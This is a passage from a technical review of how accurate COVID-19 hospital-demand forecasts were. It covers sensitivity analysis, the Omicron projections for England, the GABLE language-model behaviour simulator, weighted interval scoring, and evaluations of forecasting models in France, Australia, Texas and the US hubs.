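The effect of an error in length of stay depends on how fast admissions are growing or shrinking. In a statement on the Omicron wave, SPI-M-O (2021), SAGE's modelling subgroup, treated occupancy as proportional to length of stay, so that halving the stay would let a hospital take twice as many admissions. That is right when admissions are steady. When they are changing at rate r, occupancy is A/(r + 1/L), where A is current daily admissions, L is the mean stay in days, and r is negative if admissions are shrinking. If a modeller assumes an ICU stay of 15.6 days when the true mean is 12, an error of 30%, the bed forecast is 17% too high when admissions are doubling every 14 days and 62% too high when they are halving every 21 days.

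A modeller can also be wrong about when a relaxation takes effect. If infections fall at 0.033 a day before the relaxation takes effect and grow at 0.05 a day afterwards, a one-week error in timing changes demand on a given later date by a factor of exp(0.083 × 7), or about 1.8. The factor stays at 1.8 while the new wave keeps growing at the same rate. An error of 0.01 a day in the growth rate takes 58 days to change demand by the same factor.

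A forecast that uses the government's reopening date can be wrong by a week or more, because people may change their behavior before then. In many Mexican cities, people appear to have relaxed around Mother's Day, three weeks before the national lockdown ended. At the rates in this example, three weeks would multiply demand by 5.7.

No wave grows exponentially for ever, and near the peak the arithmetic changes. Keeling and Dyson (2024), in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak*, rewrite the SIR peak formula in terms of the growth rate r, which is the one quantity a modeller can measure early:

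share infected at the peak = s0 × [rT − ln(1 + rT)] / (1 + rT)

The peak in new infections is proportional to the share of the population susceptible at the start, and the peak in admissions is also proportional to the share admitted, so an error in either input still changes the admissions peak only in proportion. The growth rate has a larger effect, because halving it cuts the peak by more than half. With an infectious period of 7 days and half the population susceptible, new infections peak at 4.4% of the population per day if the growth rate is 0.4 per day and at 1.9% if it is 0.2.

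### Finding the inputs that matter

The simplest test is to change one input while holding the others fixed. *Reducing transmission in multiple settings is required to eliminate the risk*, an Ebola study, does this by multiplying each input by the slope of the output at the baseline values. The result holds only for small changes around that baseline, so the study adds a global analysis that covers the whole range. Length of stay shows why testing at one baseline can mislead. During the growth phase, a 30% error in length of stay produces a 17% error in forecast bed demand, so a modeller who tests it then may dismiss it, although the same error produces a 62% error in demand a few weeks later.

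In Monte Carlo sampling, the modeller varies all the inputs at once by drawing a random value for each, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results measures the uncertainty that the inputs cause together. Latin hypercube sampling covers each input's range more evenly with the same number of runs, because it divides the range into equally likely intervals and draws one value from each.

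*Fangcang shelter hospitals during the COVID-19 epidemic, Wuhan, China* reports 3,000 samples of the inputs to a model of Wuhan's temporary hospitals. The inputs were transmission rates, the share of subclinical infections and the number of beds, each sampled between 80% and 120% of its estimated value. The study then ranked the inputs by partial rank correlation, which measures how consistently the output rises or falls with one input after allowing for the others.

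Modellers know some inputs better than others, so giving every input the same 20% range, though convenient, misrepresents the uncertainty. The number of beds, for example, is hardly uncertain if hospitals have good records. The same percentage change also affects patient numbers much more for some inputs than for others. Cutting the share admitted by 20% lowers admissions by 20%. If infections are doubling every 14 days, cutting the transmission rate by 20% slows growth from 0.05 to 0.018 a day, and eight weeks later hospitals have a sixth as many patients as they would have had otherwise.

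Variance-based ranking starts from ranges that reflect what is known about each input, then divides the spread of the results among the inputs. The usual measure is the first-order Sobol index:

S_i = Var(E[y | θ_i]) / Var(y)

Here y is the forecast, θ_i is one input, and E[y | θ_i] is the average forecast when θ_i is fixed and the other inputs vary. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the true value of θ_i were known. A total-order index also includes θ_i's interactions with the other inputs. *An integrated framework for building trustworthy data-driven epidemiological models*, which applies both indices to New York City, notes that total-order indices can add up to more than 1 because an interaction between two inputs counts for both. Sonabend and colleagues used Shapley values for a similar purpose in England.

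The indices for the product formula are easy to calculate by hand if y is the logarithm of admissions, because the product becomes a sum and the variances add. Suppose a planner's standard error is 20% for the share admitted, 3 days for the date when relaxation takes effect and 0.01 a day for the growth rate afterwards. The first three columns of figures give each input's share of the variance. The last gives the factor above or below the central estimate within which 95% of outcomes fall.

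| Days after relaxation | Share admitted | Date of relaxation | Growth rate | 95% factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 33% | 51% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 28 | 22% | 34% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 56 | 10% | 15% | 75% | 3.5 |
| 90 | 4% | 7% | 89% | 6.5 |

With these numbers, better hospital records would noticeably improve a two-week forecast and make almost no difference to a three-month one.

Simulations that include chance need one more step, because two runs with identical inputs give different results. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* treats the random seed as another input with its own index. The study calculated indices for the maximum number of intensive care patients under four strategies, including phased opening and intermittent lockdown.

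### Nineteen of 940 inputs

Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, applied variance-based ranking to CovidSim, the Imperial College program behind *Report 9*. CovidSim simulates individuals and is not a compartmental model, but it has the same problem on a larger scale, with 940 parameters in its input files.

Many of these parameters, such as the vaccination settings, were not used in the COVID-19 runs. With advice from the Imperial team, Edeling and colleagues tested 60 inputs and kept the 19 that affected the output most. Running every combination of just two values per input would have taken more than 500,000 runs, so they used an adaptive method that starts with one value for each input and adds more only where the output responds. This took 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios, both with distancing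 and school closures that switched on and off according to weekly ICU cases.

The effect of social distancing on contacts, the delay before people with symptoms isolated, and the latent period together accounted for about half of the variance in cumulative deaths in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one. The latent period mattered mainly at the beginning. Interactions between inputs accounted for between a tenth and a little over a fifth of the variance.

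*Report 9* estimated 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The mean across the new runs was almost double that, with a long tail reaching five or six times the original figure. In the looser scenario, the single run with the original inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but other reasonable inputs could produce as many in under 200 days.

Edeling and colleagues also report that CovidSim magnifies uncertainty. The relative uncertainty of the inputs averaged 19.5%. That of the output was 61% in the stricter scenario, about three times as much, and 39% in the looser one, twice as much. Increases of this size are to be expected from a calculation with so many uncertain steps, and they don't mean that the program is unstable. For comparison, the product of 19 independent numbers that are each uncertain by 19.5% is uncertain by about 100%, or five times as much.

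More worryingly, recorded British deaths fell outside the simulated ranges for much of the period in both scenarios, because the simulated epidemics started too slowly. Varying the 19 inputs did not fix this, since each scenario kept R0, the triggers and the start of the epidemic the same in every run. Edeling and colleagues add that the Imperial team never claimed its settings would match deaths in the following months.

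### Severity and the Omicron peak in England

The Omicron variant reached England in November 2021, and by early December Omicron infections were doubling about every two days. Whether hospitals could cope seemed to depend on how likely an Omicron infection was to lead to hospital admission, compared with a Delta infection. A study from South Africa put this risk at 20% of Delta's (10% to 30%), while Imperial College's first British estimates ranged from 65% to 89%.

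Keeling and Dyson's group at the University of Warwick therefore ran its model with different levels of severity and control. These are some of the projections that SAGE saw in December, alongside the actual outcomes.

| Severity relative to Delta | Controls | Peak admissions per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Limited | 25,000 (17,000–43,000) |
| 50% | Weakest, similar to the actual rules | 13,600 (9,300–21,300) |
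| 50% | Strongest short lockdown | 1,850 (1,200–3,200) |
| 20% | Strict | 1,500 (590–3,700) |
| Observed | "Plan B": masks, working from home, COVID passes | 2,040 |

The observed figure is the seven-day average for 1 January 2022, taken from *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* (Manley, Bayley and colleagues, 2024). The highest single-day total was 2,370 admissions on 29 December, according to The Independent's *Covid hospital admissions fall below 1,000 for first time*. The projection of 13,600 was almost seven times the observed figure, and the bottom of its range was more than four times that figure.

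The guess that Omicron would be 50% as severe as Delta was almost exactly right. After the wave had passed, Keeling and Dyson estimated the figure at 49.3% (34% to 64%). Severity only scales the peak, so changing it alone would have closed the gap only if Omicron had been 7.5% as severe as Delta, which is below even the South African range.

Keeling and Dyson name four reasons why the peak was lower than the early projections: shorter latent and infectious periods, lower severity, faster booster vaccination and a change in behaviour. Their explanation covers all the high projections, including those in which Omicron had the same characteristics as Delta, but the projection of 13,600 already included the lower severity. It probably included the faster boosters as well, since SPI-M-O lists 850,000 boosters a day from mid-December among the Warwick model's assumptions, about the rate the health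 service reached at its busiest. That leaves the shorter latent and infectious periods and the change in behaviour to explain why this projection was too high.

Shorter periods lower the peak because the same growth rate then requires a smaller R0, so infections peak while more people are still susceptible. In the sensitivity tests in *Warwick Omicron Modelling* (Keeling and Dyson, 6 January 2022), admissions peaked at over 10,000 a day when Omicron had half of Delta's severity and the same generation time. The latest hospital data had already ruled out that peak. Admissions peaked at around 2,000 a day when Omicron had a fifth of Delta's severity and half its generation time. The lower severity alone would reduce the peak from 10,000 to 4,000, so halving the generation time must have halved it again. The later review found Omicron's periods only slightly shorter than Delta's, which suggests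 the real effect was smaller.

Most of the gap therefore comes from behaviour, which Keeling and Dyson also consider arguably the most important factor. In the scenario with the weakest controls, the modellers assumed that behaviour would hold the reproduction number, before allowing for immunity, at 68% of its pre-pandemic level. In the later fit, this percentage fell from about 65% to about 35% during December. The modellers had expected a drop that large only under a new lockdown, for which their two stronger options assumed 38% and 26%. With the final estimates of everything else but no increase in caution, the model gives a peak of around 27,000 (20,000 to 44,000).

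The timing supports this explanation. The daily growth advantage of Omicron over Delta fell by about half, from 0.4 to 0.2, and the change came on 13 December in all seven English regions. Both variants spread through the same contacts, so halving contacts would halve the difference between their growth rates. An error of 0.2 a day in the growth rate multiplies the forecast by four in a week.

How people changed their behaviour is less clear. The Plan B rules had begun on 8 December, rapid testing rose steeply, and schools and offices closed for Christmas. National surveys recorded more testing, more mask-wearing and fewer contacts. But the behaviour parameter in the Warwick model reflects anything that slows all variants equally, so some of the drop may have had causes other than behaviour.

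SPI-M-O acknowledged this weakness in its statement of 19 December, writing that neither Warwick nor the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had tried to predict how people would respond to perceived risk, and that such a response could change the peak in either direction. It advised against relying on the precise numbers. The London School's revised projections were also too high, with peaks of 4,000 to 7,000 a day even on optimistic assumptions.

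Severity is also hard to define with a single percentage. SPI-M-O distinguished intrinsic severity, which compares people of the same age, vaccination status and infection history, from realised severity, which compares everyone who catches each variant. If a variant infects many vaccinated people who would not have caught the previous one, its realised severity can be lower even if its intrinsic severity is the same. Warwick's "50% severity" could mean either a milder virus or vaccines that prevent 92.5% of severe disease instead of 85%.

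The difference in admission risk between Omicron and Delta also depended on age. According to the MRC Biostatistics Unit's *COVID-19 hospitalisation risk for Omicron compared with Delta VOCs, by age group* (2022), the hazard of admission for people in their sixties with Omicron was a quarter of that with Delta, while for children under 10 there was no difference. The average difference across all ages therefore changes as the wave moves from one age group to another.

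Some patients counted as COVID-19 admissions had also come to hospital for another reason and happened to test positive, or may have caught the virus there, according to an official paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. If the count of 2,040 includes such patients, the projection overestimated admissions caused by COVID-19 by even more.

Better fitting could not have corrected the December projections. When Keeling and Dyson reran the analysis every five days, most projections matched the peak only with data up to 11 January, ten days after the peak. Before then, as in Mexico, severity could not be separated from the other unknowns using the data, and the projections depended largely on the starting assumptions. In a simulated epidemic where they fixed the growth rate at its true value, the median projected peak was 233% of the true peak under a vague assumption about the share admitted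 to hospital. When they centred that assumption on the correct share, the median was 48% of the true peak.

### Generating behaviour with language models

If behaviour causes the largest errors, a modeller can try to predict it along with the epidemic. The older approach uses a formula in which contacts fall as infections or deaths rise, but the modeller has to decide in advance how people respond to influences such as school closures and fatigue. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, instead use a language model to predict these responses. They call the system GABLE and test it on France.

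It starts from diaries in which French people recorded everyone they had met on a normal day before the pandemic. For each simulated week, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The language model receives a diary, the person's age, the restrictions in force and how long they have lasted, and the current state of the epidemic. It decides which of the contacts in the diary still take place.
2. The program combines the remaining contacts into a contact matrix.
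3. An age-structured compartmental model uses the matrix to project infections and hospital admissions.
4. The projected admissions go back to the language model as the state of the epidemic for the following week.

Mao and colleagues compared three language models on past data, then used one, GPT-4o mini, to make four-week forecasts from 13 consecutive weeks in autumn 2020. When they gave the model the restrictions that France went on to impose, but no later hospital data, the average error in weekly admissions was 2.8% after one week and 21.7% after four. A constant error of 0.007 a day in the growth rate would also produce a 21.7% error after four weeks.

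A real forecaster doesn't know what restrictions are coming, so in a second test the team assumed that the rules in force on the day of each forecast would stay in place. They scored the results with the weighted interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and misses, so lower is better. GABLE scored 1,298 on average. The same epidemic model with contacts derived from mobility data and then held constant scored 2,443. Simple statistical methods did even worse on average, although the best of them matched GABLE for one-week forecasts.

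The largest errors were in the forecasts for the weeks beginning 12 and 26 October, just before France's second lockdown. GABLE assumed the old rules would continue, so it projected far too many contacts. When restrictions tightened considerably, its projected contacts were 11% above the later reconstruction after one week and 50% above it after four. When the rules hardly changed, the difference was under 3% for the first two weeks. The worst errors therefore came from not knowing what the government would do, which can't be inferred from any description of the public's behaviour.

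Mao and colleagues then simulated different lockdown dates. In the model, keeping France's October measures instead of locking down increased admissions over the next four weeks by 45.8%. Relaxing the lockdown one week later reduced admissions over four weeks by 5.3% and contacts by 2.9%.

A reduction of 5.3% is much smaller than the factor of 1.8 for a week's error in the date of relaxation, partly because the French relaxation was mild. Keeping the stricter rules for all four weeks lowered contacts by only 10.8%, so relaxing them raised contacts by about 12%. If Rt is near 1, that adds roughly 0.015 a day to the growth rate, and a week's delay then lowers demand on a later date by about 10%. The effect on a four-week total is smaller because many of the patients caught the virus before the rules changed. The 5.3% is plausible for that relaxation, but a planner should not apply it to a full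 reopening or to bed demand two months later.

One reason for caution about GABLE is that no contact survey covered the same period, so Mao and colleagues could check the generated contacts only against mobility data and hospital admissions. The three language models also disagreed, with averages between 4.0 and 5.8 contacts a day during the second lockdown. They could only keep or delete contacts from an old diary, so they couldn't represent masks or open windows. A correction factor, fitted to past admissions and then held constant, accounts for those effects and any general bias. Its median for GPT-4o mini was 1.59, so the generated contacts were usually too few to explain the admissions. A good forecast is therefore partly due to the correction, not just the language model.

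The language models may also have been trained on accounts of the French epidemic, including its outcome. The team removed the dates and described the disease only as a feverish respiratory infection. They then ran one test with more clues removed and another that named the epidemic, and the results hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the results would be just as similar if the models could identify COVID-19 even with the clues removed. Mao and colleagues accept that only a new epidemic can settle the matter.

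### Errors that no parameter range covers

Edeling and colleagues separate uncertainty about a model's parameter values from uncertainty about the scenario, such as which restrictions apply, and about the model's structure. Structural errors are the hardest to allow for, because a modeller can widen the range for the length of stay but can't set a range for a process that the model leaves out. Sobol indices don't help either, because they divide up only the variance that the model produces.

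A new variant is the clearest example. From September to November 2021, Delta infections in England stayed roughly level, so a careful modeller would have centred the growth rate on zero, perhaps with a standard error of 0.01 a day. A few weeks later Omicron was growing at 0.4 a day. An interval wide enough to include that rate would be useless for planning, since four weeks of such growth multiplies infections more than 70,000-fold. Modellers can run a separate scenario with a hypothetical variant, but they have to invent its transmissibility, severity and date of arrival. Keeling and Dyson describe a balance between including too few uncertainties, which hides outcomes that policy advisers need to know about, and including so many that the projection has no predictive value.

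The problem grows with the length of the projection. In July 2020, Barman, Nayak and colleagues projected the Indian epidemic over 900 days in *Modeling Control, Lockdown & Exit Strategies for COVID-19 Pandemic in India*. They used a compartmental model with 16 age groups, fitted to data up to 15 May. In the scenario they considered closest to Indian policy, a first wave peaked at the end of December 2020 with over 12 million active cases, and a second, nearly three times as large, peaked in January 2022.

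The model's one good result was its figure of 436,885 active cases for 20 July 2020, which was 9% above the recorded 401,606. This agreement is weak evidence that its projection for the end of December is accurate, because an error of 0.01 a day in the growth rate from 20 July onwards would make that projection wrong by a factor of five.

Perfect parameter values would not have been enough to forecast the second peak correctly, because the model had a single strain of the virus and no vaccination. Barman and colleagues wrote that a vaccine or medicine could stop the second wave, and they listed multiple strains among the features they hoped to add. By January 2022, Delta and Omicron had appeared and vaccination had been under way for about a year.

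## How accurate short-term forecasts were

Errors have less time to grow in forecasts for the next four weeks. An error of 0.01 a day in the growth rate changes a two-week forecast of admissions by only about 15%, and many of the patients who will be admitted in those two weeks have already caught the virus. Short forecasts are also easy to check, because the outcome is known within a month.

### Scoring a forecast

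The simplest score is the absolute error, the distance between the central forecast and the outcome. It ignores the prediction interval, which a hospital planning for a bad week needs most.

Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals, which should be about 90% for 90% intervals. For EpiBeds, coverage was 77%. Capistran and colleagues' test in Mexico measured coverage on one side only, by counting how often demand stayed below an upper bound. Coverage can't be the only test, because a forecaster could reach exactly 90% by giving very wide intervals nine times out of ten and very narrow ones the tenth time.

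The weighted interval score (WIS) combines accuracy and width. Take an interval from l to u that the outcome y should miss with probability α, so that α = 0.2 for an 80% interval. Its interval score is

```
IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval, or 0 if y is inside)
```

The WIS combines the scores of K such intervals with the error of the median forecast m:

```
WIS = [ 0.5 |y − m| + (α1/2) IS1 + ... + (αK/2) ISK ] / (K + 0.5)
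```

A lower weighted interval score (WIS) means a better forecast. The score is in the same units as the forecast, such as beds, and equals the absolute error when it is calculated from the median alone. The American and European forecast hubs, which collect predictions from many teams, use the median and 11 intervals. The WIS is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probabilities they believe.

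Suppose 200 COVID-19 patients are in intensive care today, and there are three forecasts of the number in two weeks. The naive forecast uses today's number as its central estimate. Models A and B both predict 240 patients, but A gives a much narrower range. The scores below use a single 80% interval for each forecast.

| | Median | 80% interval | WIS if 245 patients | WIS if 300 | WIS if 190 | Average |
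|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 200 | 150–250 | 21.7 | 73.3 | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| Model A | 240 | 230–250 | 3.0 | 54.7 | 44.7 | 34.1 |
| Model B | 240 | 180–300 | 9.7 | 28.0 | 24.7 | 20.8 |

If the outcome is 190 beds, for example, model A's median is off by 50, which adds 25 to the total. Its interval is 20 beds wide, which adds 2, and the outcome falls 40 beds outside it, which adds 40. The total of 67 is divided by 1.5 to give a score of 44.7.

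Model A has by far the best score when it is right, but it is overconfident, so its average score over the three outcomes is barely better than the naive forecast's. Dividing each model's average by the naive average gives a relative WIS of 0.97 for model A and 0.59 for model B. A model with a relative WIS above 1 scores worse than the assumption that next week will look like this week. That assumption is hard to beat because bed numbers often change little in two weeks, and in the table the naive forecast has the best score when the wave turns.

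Because the WIS is measured in beds, large places and high peaks dominate its average. Some evaluators therefore score the logarithm of the count, so that a 10% error has about the same weight in a small state as in a large one.

### COVIDici in France

*Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France* (Massey, Boennec and colleagues, 2024) tested a compartmental model, COVIDici, against three much simpler methods. COVIDici produced public forecasts of ICU occupancy for France, its regions and its departments. In the model, a patient's chance of leaving a compartment depends on how long the patient has been there, so lengths of stay don't have to be exponentially distributed. The team fitted the model to daily ICU admissions and assumed that transmission would continue as in recent weeks.

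They scored the original forecasts at weekly intervals from 30 January to 2 December 2021, for metropolitan France and its 13 regions. The competing methods were:

- a naive forecast;
- AR-Lasso, a regression on occupancy over the previous 21 days that keeps only the most useful days;
- ETS+ARIMA, a combination of two standard ways to extrapolate a series from its own past.

Two weeks ahead, COVIDici had a clearly lower median absolute error than the naive forecast in only 4 of the 14 areas, and ETS+ARIMA clearly beat it in 5. Four weeks ahead, no other method clearly beat COVIDici in any area, and COVIDici beat at least one of them in 7.

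"Clearly" here means at the 90% confidence level, which is lenient when there are 42 comparisons at each horizon. Chance alone would produce about four clear differences, two in each direction. At four weeks there were ten, all in COVIDici's favour, and Massey and colleagues think chance is unlikely to explain them. But the comparisons are far from independent, because French regions went through the same waves at roughly the same time and four-week forecasts made a week apart overlap. The confidence intervals don't account for this. COVIDici's advantage at four weeks is probably real, but this dependence weakens the evidence for it.

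COVIDici did much worse on the WIS. It beat a competitor in only one comparison, in Normandy, and at least one competitor beat it in 10 of the 14 areas. It did worse because its intervals were far too narrow. They included the uncertainty in the model's estimate of average occupancy but left out most of the variation of real counts around that average. The team had also assumed Poisson errors, which usually makes intervals narrower still. They couldn't easily correct such problems afterwards because each update of the model took more than four hours on 115 processor cores.

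Massey and colleagues used the median error over time because a few very large errors near the peaks would have dominated the mean. They acknowledge that the median mostly reflects the weeks between waves, when a forecast matters least, so they also tested how well the models predicted whether ICU occupancy would exceed a given share of its first-wave peak. In forecasts made four weeks ahead, COVIDici missed fewer of these overloads than AR-Lasso or the naive forecast at most thresholds, and about as many as ETS+ARIMA.

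AR-Lasso did fairly well on the weighted interval score (WIS). It avoided large errors by rarely predicting high numbers, so it gave little warning of an overload. A hospital that chose its forecasting method by average score alone could have picked AR-Lasso despite this weakness.

### Ward and intensive care forecasts in Australia

Australia had two large Omicron waves between March and September 2022, the first from the BA.2 lineage and the second from BA.4 and BA.5. Every week, Tobin, Walker and colleagues sent national committees a 21-day forecast of ward and ICU occupancy for each of the eight states and territories. They describe the method in *A modular approach to forecasting COVID-19 hospital bed occupancy* (2024).

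They separated the epidemic from the hospital. Other groups forecast cases, using up to four different models, and Tobin's team calculated beds from those cases in three steps:

1. They estimated the share of cases entering hospital, and the share of hospital patients entering intensive care, from the most recent week of records for each age group.
2. They simulated patients moving through the ward, the ICU and back to the ward, with lengths of stay estimated from New South Wales records.
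3. They kept 1,000 simulations that matched the bed counts of the most recent week. At first, ward numbers had to be within 10% of the real count and ICU numbers within 20%, or within 10 beds if that was larger. If too few simulations qualified, the team loosened the limits.

On average, the forecasts were too low for dates before a peak and too high for dates after it. Forecasts that react late tend to produce this pattern. A naive forecast's errors come entirely from this delay, since its graph is the real curve shifted to the right.

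In New South Wales, forecasts made two to three weeks before the April peak in ward patients predicted it well. Forecasts of the next wave were less accurate. Those from late May and early June were too low, and the team did not predict the growth until late June, almost a month after ward numbers had stopped falling and begun to rise slowly. The case forecasters also added the faster spread of BA.4 and BA.5 to their models in late June. In mid-July the team predicted the height of the peak very well but not its date, expecting numbers to keep rising into August.

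Across the country, forecasts made one or two weeks before a peak usually predicted its height about right. Those made three weeks before mostly predicted further growth, but their wide intervals gave planners a reasonable idea of the uncertainty.

Tobin and colleagues scored the logarithm of bed counts with the continuous ranked probability score, which the WIS approaches as the number of intervals increases. Ward forecasts generally scored better than the case forecasts they were based on. Bed numbers change slowly because many of next week's patients are already in hospital. If stays are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 days, about half of today's patients will still be there in a week.

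Forecasts were least accurate in the smallest states and territories, partly because errors were measured on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the difference between 4 and 6 patients counts as much as the difference between 400 and 600, although two patients are too few to matter for hospital planning. The main results don't include a naive forecast that assumes no change, so they show when the forecasts were wrong but not how much they improved on that baseline.

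### The dispute over the Texas model

Austin's staged alert system came with forecasts from a compartmental model built at the University of Texas. Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024) judged these forecasts harshly in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They compared 246 sets of forecasts published from August 2020 to April 2022 with the actual numbers of hospital patients, ICU patients and deaths up to 20 days later.

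The median error for hospital and ICU patients was positive, so the model usually predicted too many patients. Errors were larger when the numbers had been rising over the previous 14 days. In one regression, the average error for hospital patients was 126 higher in rising periods than in falling ones. The bias was weaker for deaths. Sudhakar and colleagues call the predictability of these errors "shocking", and they apply their conclusions to every compartmental model based on differential equations.

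The Texas group had already reported the same bias in *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data*. They evaluated their model from March 2020 to early February 2021 and said it tended to predict too much demand, particularly at peaks. The table gives the share of daily counts that fell inside the 95% prediction intervals.

| | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead | 3 weeks ahead |
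|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | 92.9% | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| ICU patients | 89.7% | 88.1% | 87.0% |

In forecasts made three weeks ahead, about one in eight counts fell outside the 95% interval, when only one in twenty should have. These forecasts were overconfident, but much less so than COVIDici's.

The group also compared the model with a random walk (a naive forecast with an interval around it), an ARIMA model and a version of their own model without mobile-phone mobility data. The central forecasts of all four had similar errors on average, but during surges the random walk and ARIMA failed to predict either the exponential growth or the rapid decline. The version without mobility data had the best coverage, but only because its intervals were wider. *Collaborative modeling key to improving outbreak response*, a commentary by the directors of the US forecast hub, praises the honesty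 of this evaluation but doubts that mobility data would help as much elsewhere, for instance where most people are vaccinated.

Both evaluations found that the forecasts were too high near peaks, but they reached different conclusions about whether the forecasts were useful. Sudhakar and colleagues can't settle that question because they tested no alternative. A naive forecast is too low whenever numbers are rising, which is more dangerous for a hospital than a forecast that is too high. In January 2021, the Texas forecasts indicated that Austin might run out of ICU beds. This was hardly a false alarm, since ICU occupancy then peaked just below capacity.

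The critics have a strong point because they classified each period as rising or falling using only data available on the day of the forecast. The modellers could therefore have measured their average error in earlier surges and corrected for it.

The claim is much less convincing when extended to all compartmental models. ETS+ARIMA has no compartments, yet in early September 2021 its four-week forecast for France was more than double the actual ICU occupancy. Australia's forecasts, which used compartments, were too low before the peaks. Some of the causes that Sudhakar and colleagues suggest also fit the Texas model poorly. For example, they blame the assumption that everyone mixes evenly, but acknowledge that the model divides people by age and risk.

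### Why the largest errors come at turning points

Any method that extrapolates a trend will fail when the trend reverses. Suppose hospital admissions have been growing by 5% a day. If growth continues, they double in 14 days. A forecast that extends the trend is right, and a naive forecast, which assumes admissions stay at today's level, is too low by a factor of two. If admissions instead start falling by 3.3% a day, they drop to 63% of today's level over the same 14 days. The naive forecast is then too high by a factor of 1.6, and the extended trend is too high by a factor of 3.2.

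Hospital data also show the turn late, because admissions keep rising for more than a week after infections peak. Massey and colleagues give this delay as one reason COVIDici missed by so much at peaks and troughs, and as the reason it did poorly at short horizons. Statistical methods can use earlier signals, such as positive tests. According to Massey and colleagues, a French ensemble of statistical models that used such signals worked well for up to two weeks but had more trouble beyond that, when the future patients had not yet been tested.

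A forecast can also change the outcome. Austin's largest errors came shortly after the city moved to its strictest alert stage. City leaders had publicised the pessimistic forecasts to persuade people to be careful, and if people listened, their caution made the forecasts wrong. Massey and colleagues make the same point about French restrictions. The predicted curve might have occurred without the restrictions, but the score compares the forecast with the curve that followed them.

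This explanation is plausible but convenient for modellers, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. It also can't account for errors at the bottom of a wave, such as the missed growth in New South Wales. The directors of the US hub wrote in 2022 that rapid declines often had no clear explanation even with hindsight, and gave January 2021 and January 2022 as examples.

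### Why averaging several models helped

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub has collected weekly forecasts from many teams since April 2020 and combined them into an ensemble. By May 2022 it had received over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025) in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*.

Averaging helps because different models make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out. If n models have errors of the same typical size σ, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the average error is

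σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging ten models with uncorrelated errors reduces the typical error to 32% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten models reduce it only to 74%, and adding more cannot reduce it below 71%.

*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) argues that an ensemble needs models with independent errors as well as accurate ones. Suppose a hospital has a model with a typical error of 10 beds. Averaging its forecasts with those of an equally accurate model reduces the typical error only to 9.7 beds if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging them with those of a less accurate model, with a typical error of 13 beds, reduces it to 8.2 beds if the errors are uncorrelated.

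The US hub's main evaluation was of death forecasts. According to Sudhakar and colleagues, single models often had large errors, especially at long horizons, while the ensemble had lower errors and better calibrated intervals. They describe the study as an evaluation of hospital and ICU admissions, but its title refers to mortality. Tobin and colleagues cite this study and the European hub's evaluation as evidence that ensembles improve forecasts, and they believe that using an ensemble of case forecasts improved their own bed forecasts.

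Deaths are also easier to forecast than cases at these horizons, because most of the people who will die in the next two weeks are already infected, and many are in hospital.

Averaging forecasts does little to reduce errors at turning points, because all the teams use the same delayed data and tend to miss the turn together. The correlation between their errors (ρ in the formula) is therefore close to 1 when the errors are largest.

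The hubs' forecasts also had practical limits for hospitals. The European hub published national forecasts of cases, deaths and hospital admissions, but not ICU occupancy or forecasts for individual regions, which was one reason for building COVIDici. Both hubs also published a separate interval for each date, which Tobin and colleagues explain a bed model can't use. If transmission is higher than expected, cases are likely to be high on every day of the forecast. If a modeller instead draws each day's cases independently from its interval, high days cancel out low ones and the range for total patients is too narrow. Tobin and colleagues recommend that hubs publish complete simulated epidemics instead.

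### Adding a peak to statistical forecasts

Statistical methods often beat mechanistic ones in direct comparisons, as Gibson and colleagues note, but most of them have no reason to expect that a wave will ever end. A compartmental model does, because it keeps track of how many people are still susceptible. Gibson and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Texas model, added this one feature to ordinary statistical forecasts. They call the method epimodulation:

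adjusted forecast = original forecast × exp(−θ × sum of the original forecasts up to that date)

Suppose a statistical model predicts 1,000, 1,200, 1,440 and 1,728 admissions over the next four weeks, growing by 20% a week. With θ = 0.0001, the adjusted forecasts are 905, 963, 1,001 and 1,010, so predicted admissions level off. The correction is stronger when the original forecast is higher.

The team sets θ to the value that would have made earlier forecasts most accurate. In their simulated epidemic, θ stays at zero until growth first slows, so the method does not help forecast the first peak of a new disease. The method needs no assumption about why earlier waves ended. If people became more careful whenever hospitals filled up, θ will include the effect of that caution.

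Gibson and colleagues tested the method retrospectively on US hospital admissions from October 2020 to September 2023, with ARIMA and two other statistical models.

| Reduction in mean absolute error | ARIMA | Holt-Winters | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | 10.0% | 12.5% | 8.2% |
| One week ahead | 3.9% | 5.7% | −2.0% |
| Four weeks ahead | 12.3% | 15.2% | 11.3% |
| First Omicron wave | 19.0% | 23.3% | 19.8% |

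The abstract gives the overall average as 9.1%, but the three models' figures average 10.2%. Nearly all of the benefit came around the peaks. The method also improved the US hub's ensemble, by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% before and during peaks. This confirms that averaging had not removed all of the error around peaks, and that some of the remaining error was predictable.

These gains are useful but not large. The extrapolated trend in the earlier example was too high by a factor of 3.2, and reducing an error of that size by a fifth would still leave a poor forecast.

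Other hybrids combine equations and data differently. The Texas model uses SEIR equations but sets the transmission rate from mobility data and a random drift, and GABLE gets its contacts from a language model. The Australian forecasters fed an ensemble that included a statistical model into a compartmental model of the hospital. All of these use equations for the parts of the process that modellers understand well, such as the delay before admission, and data for behaviour, which they understand poorly.

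### Forecasting programs written by AI

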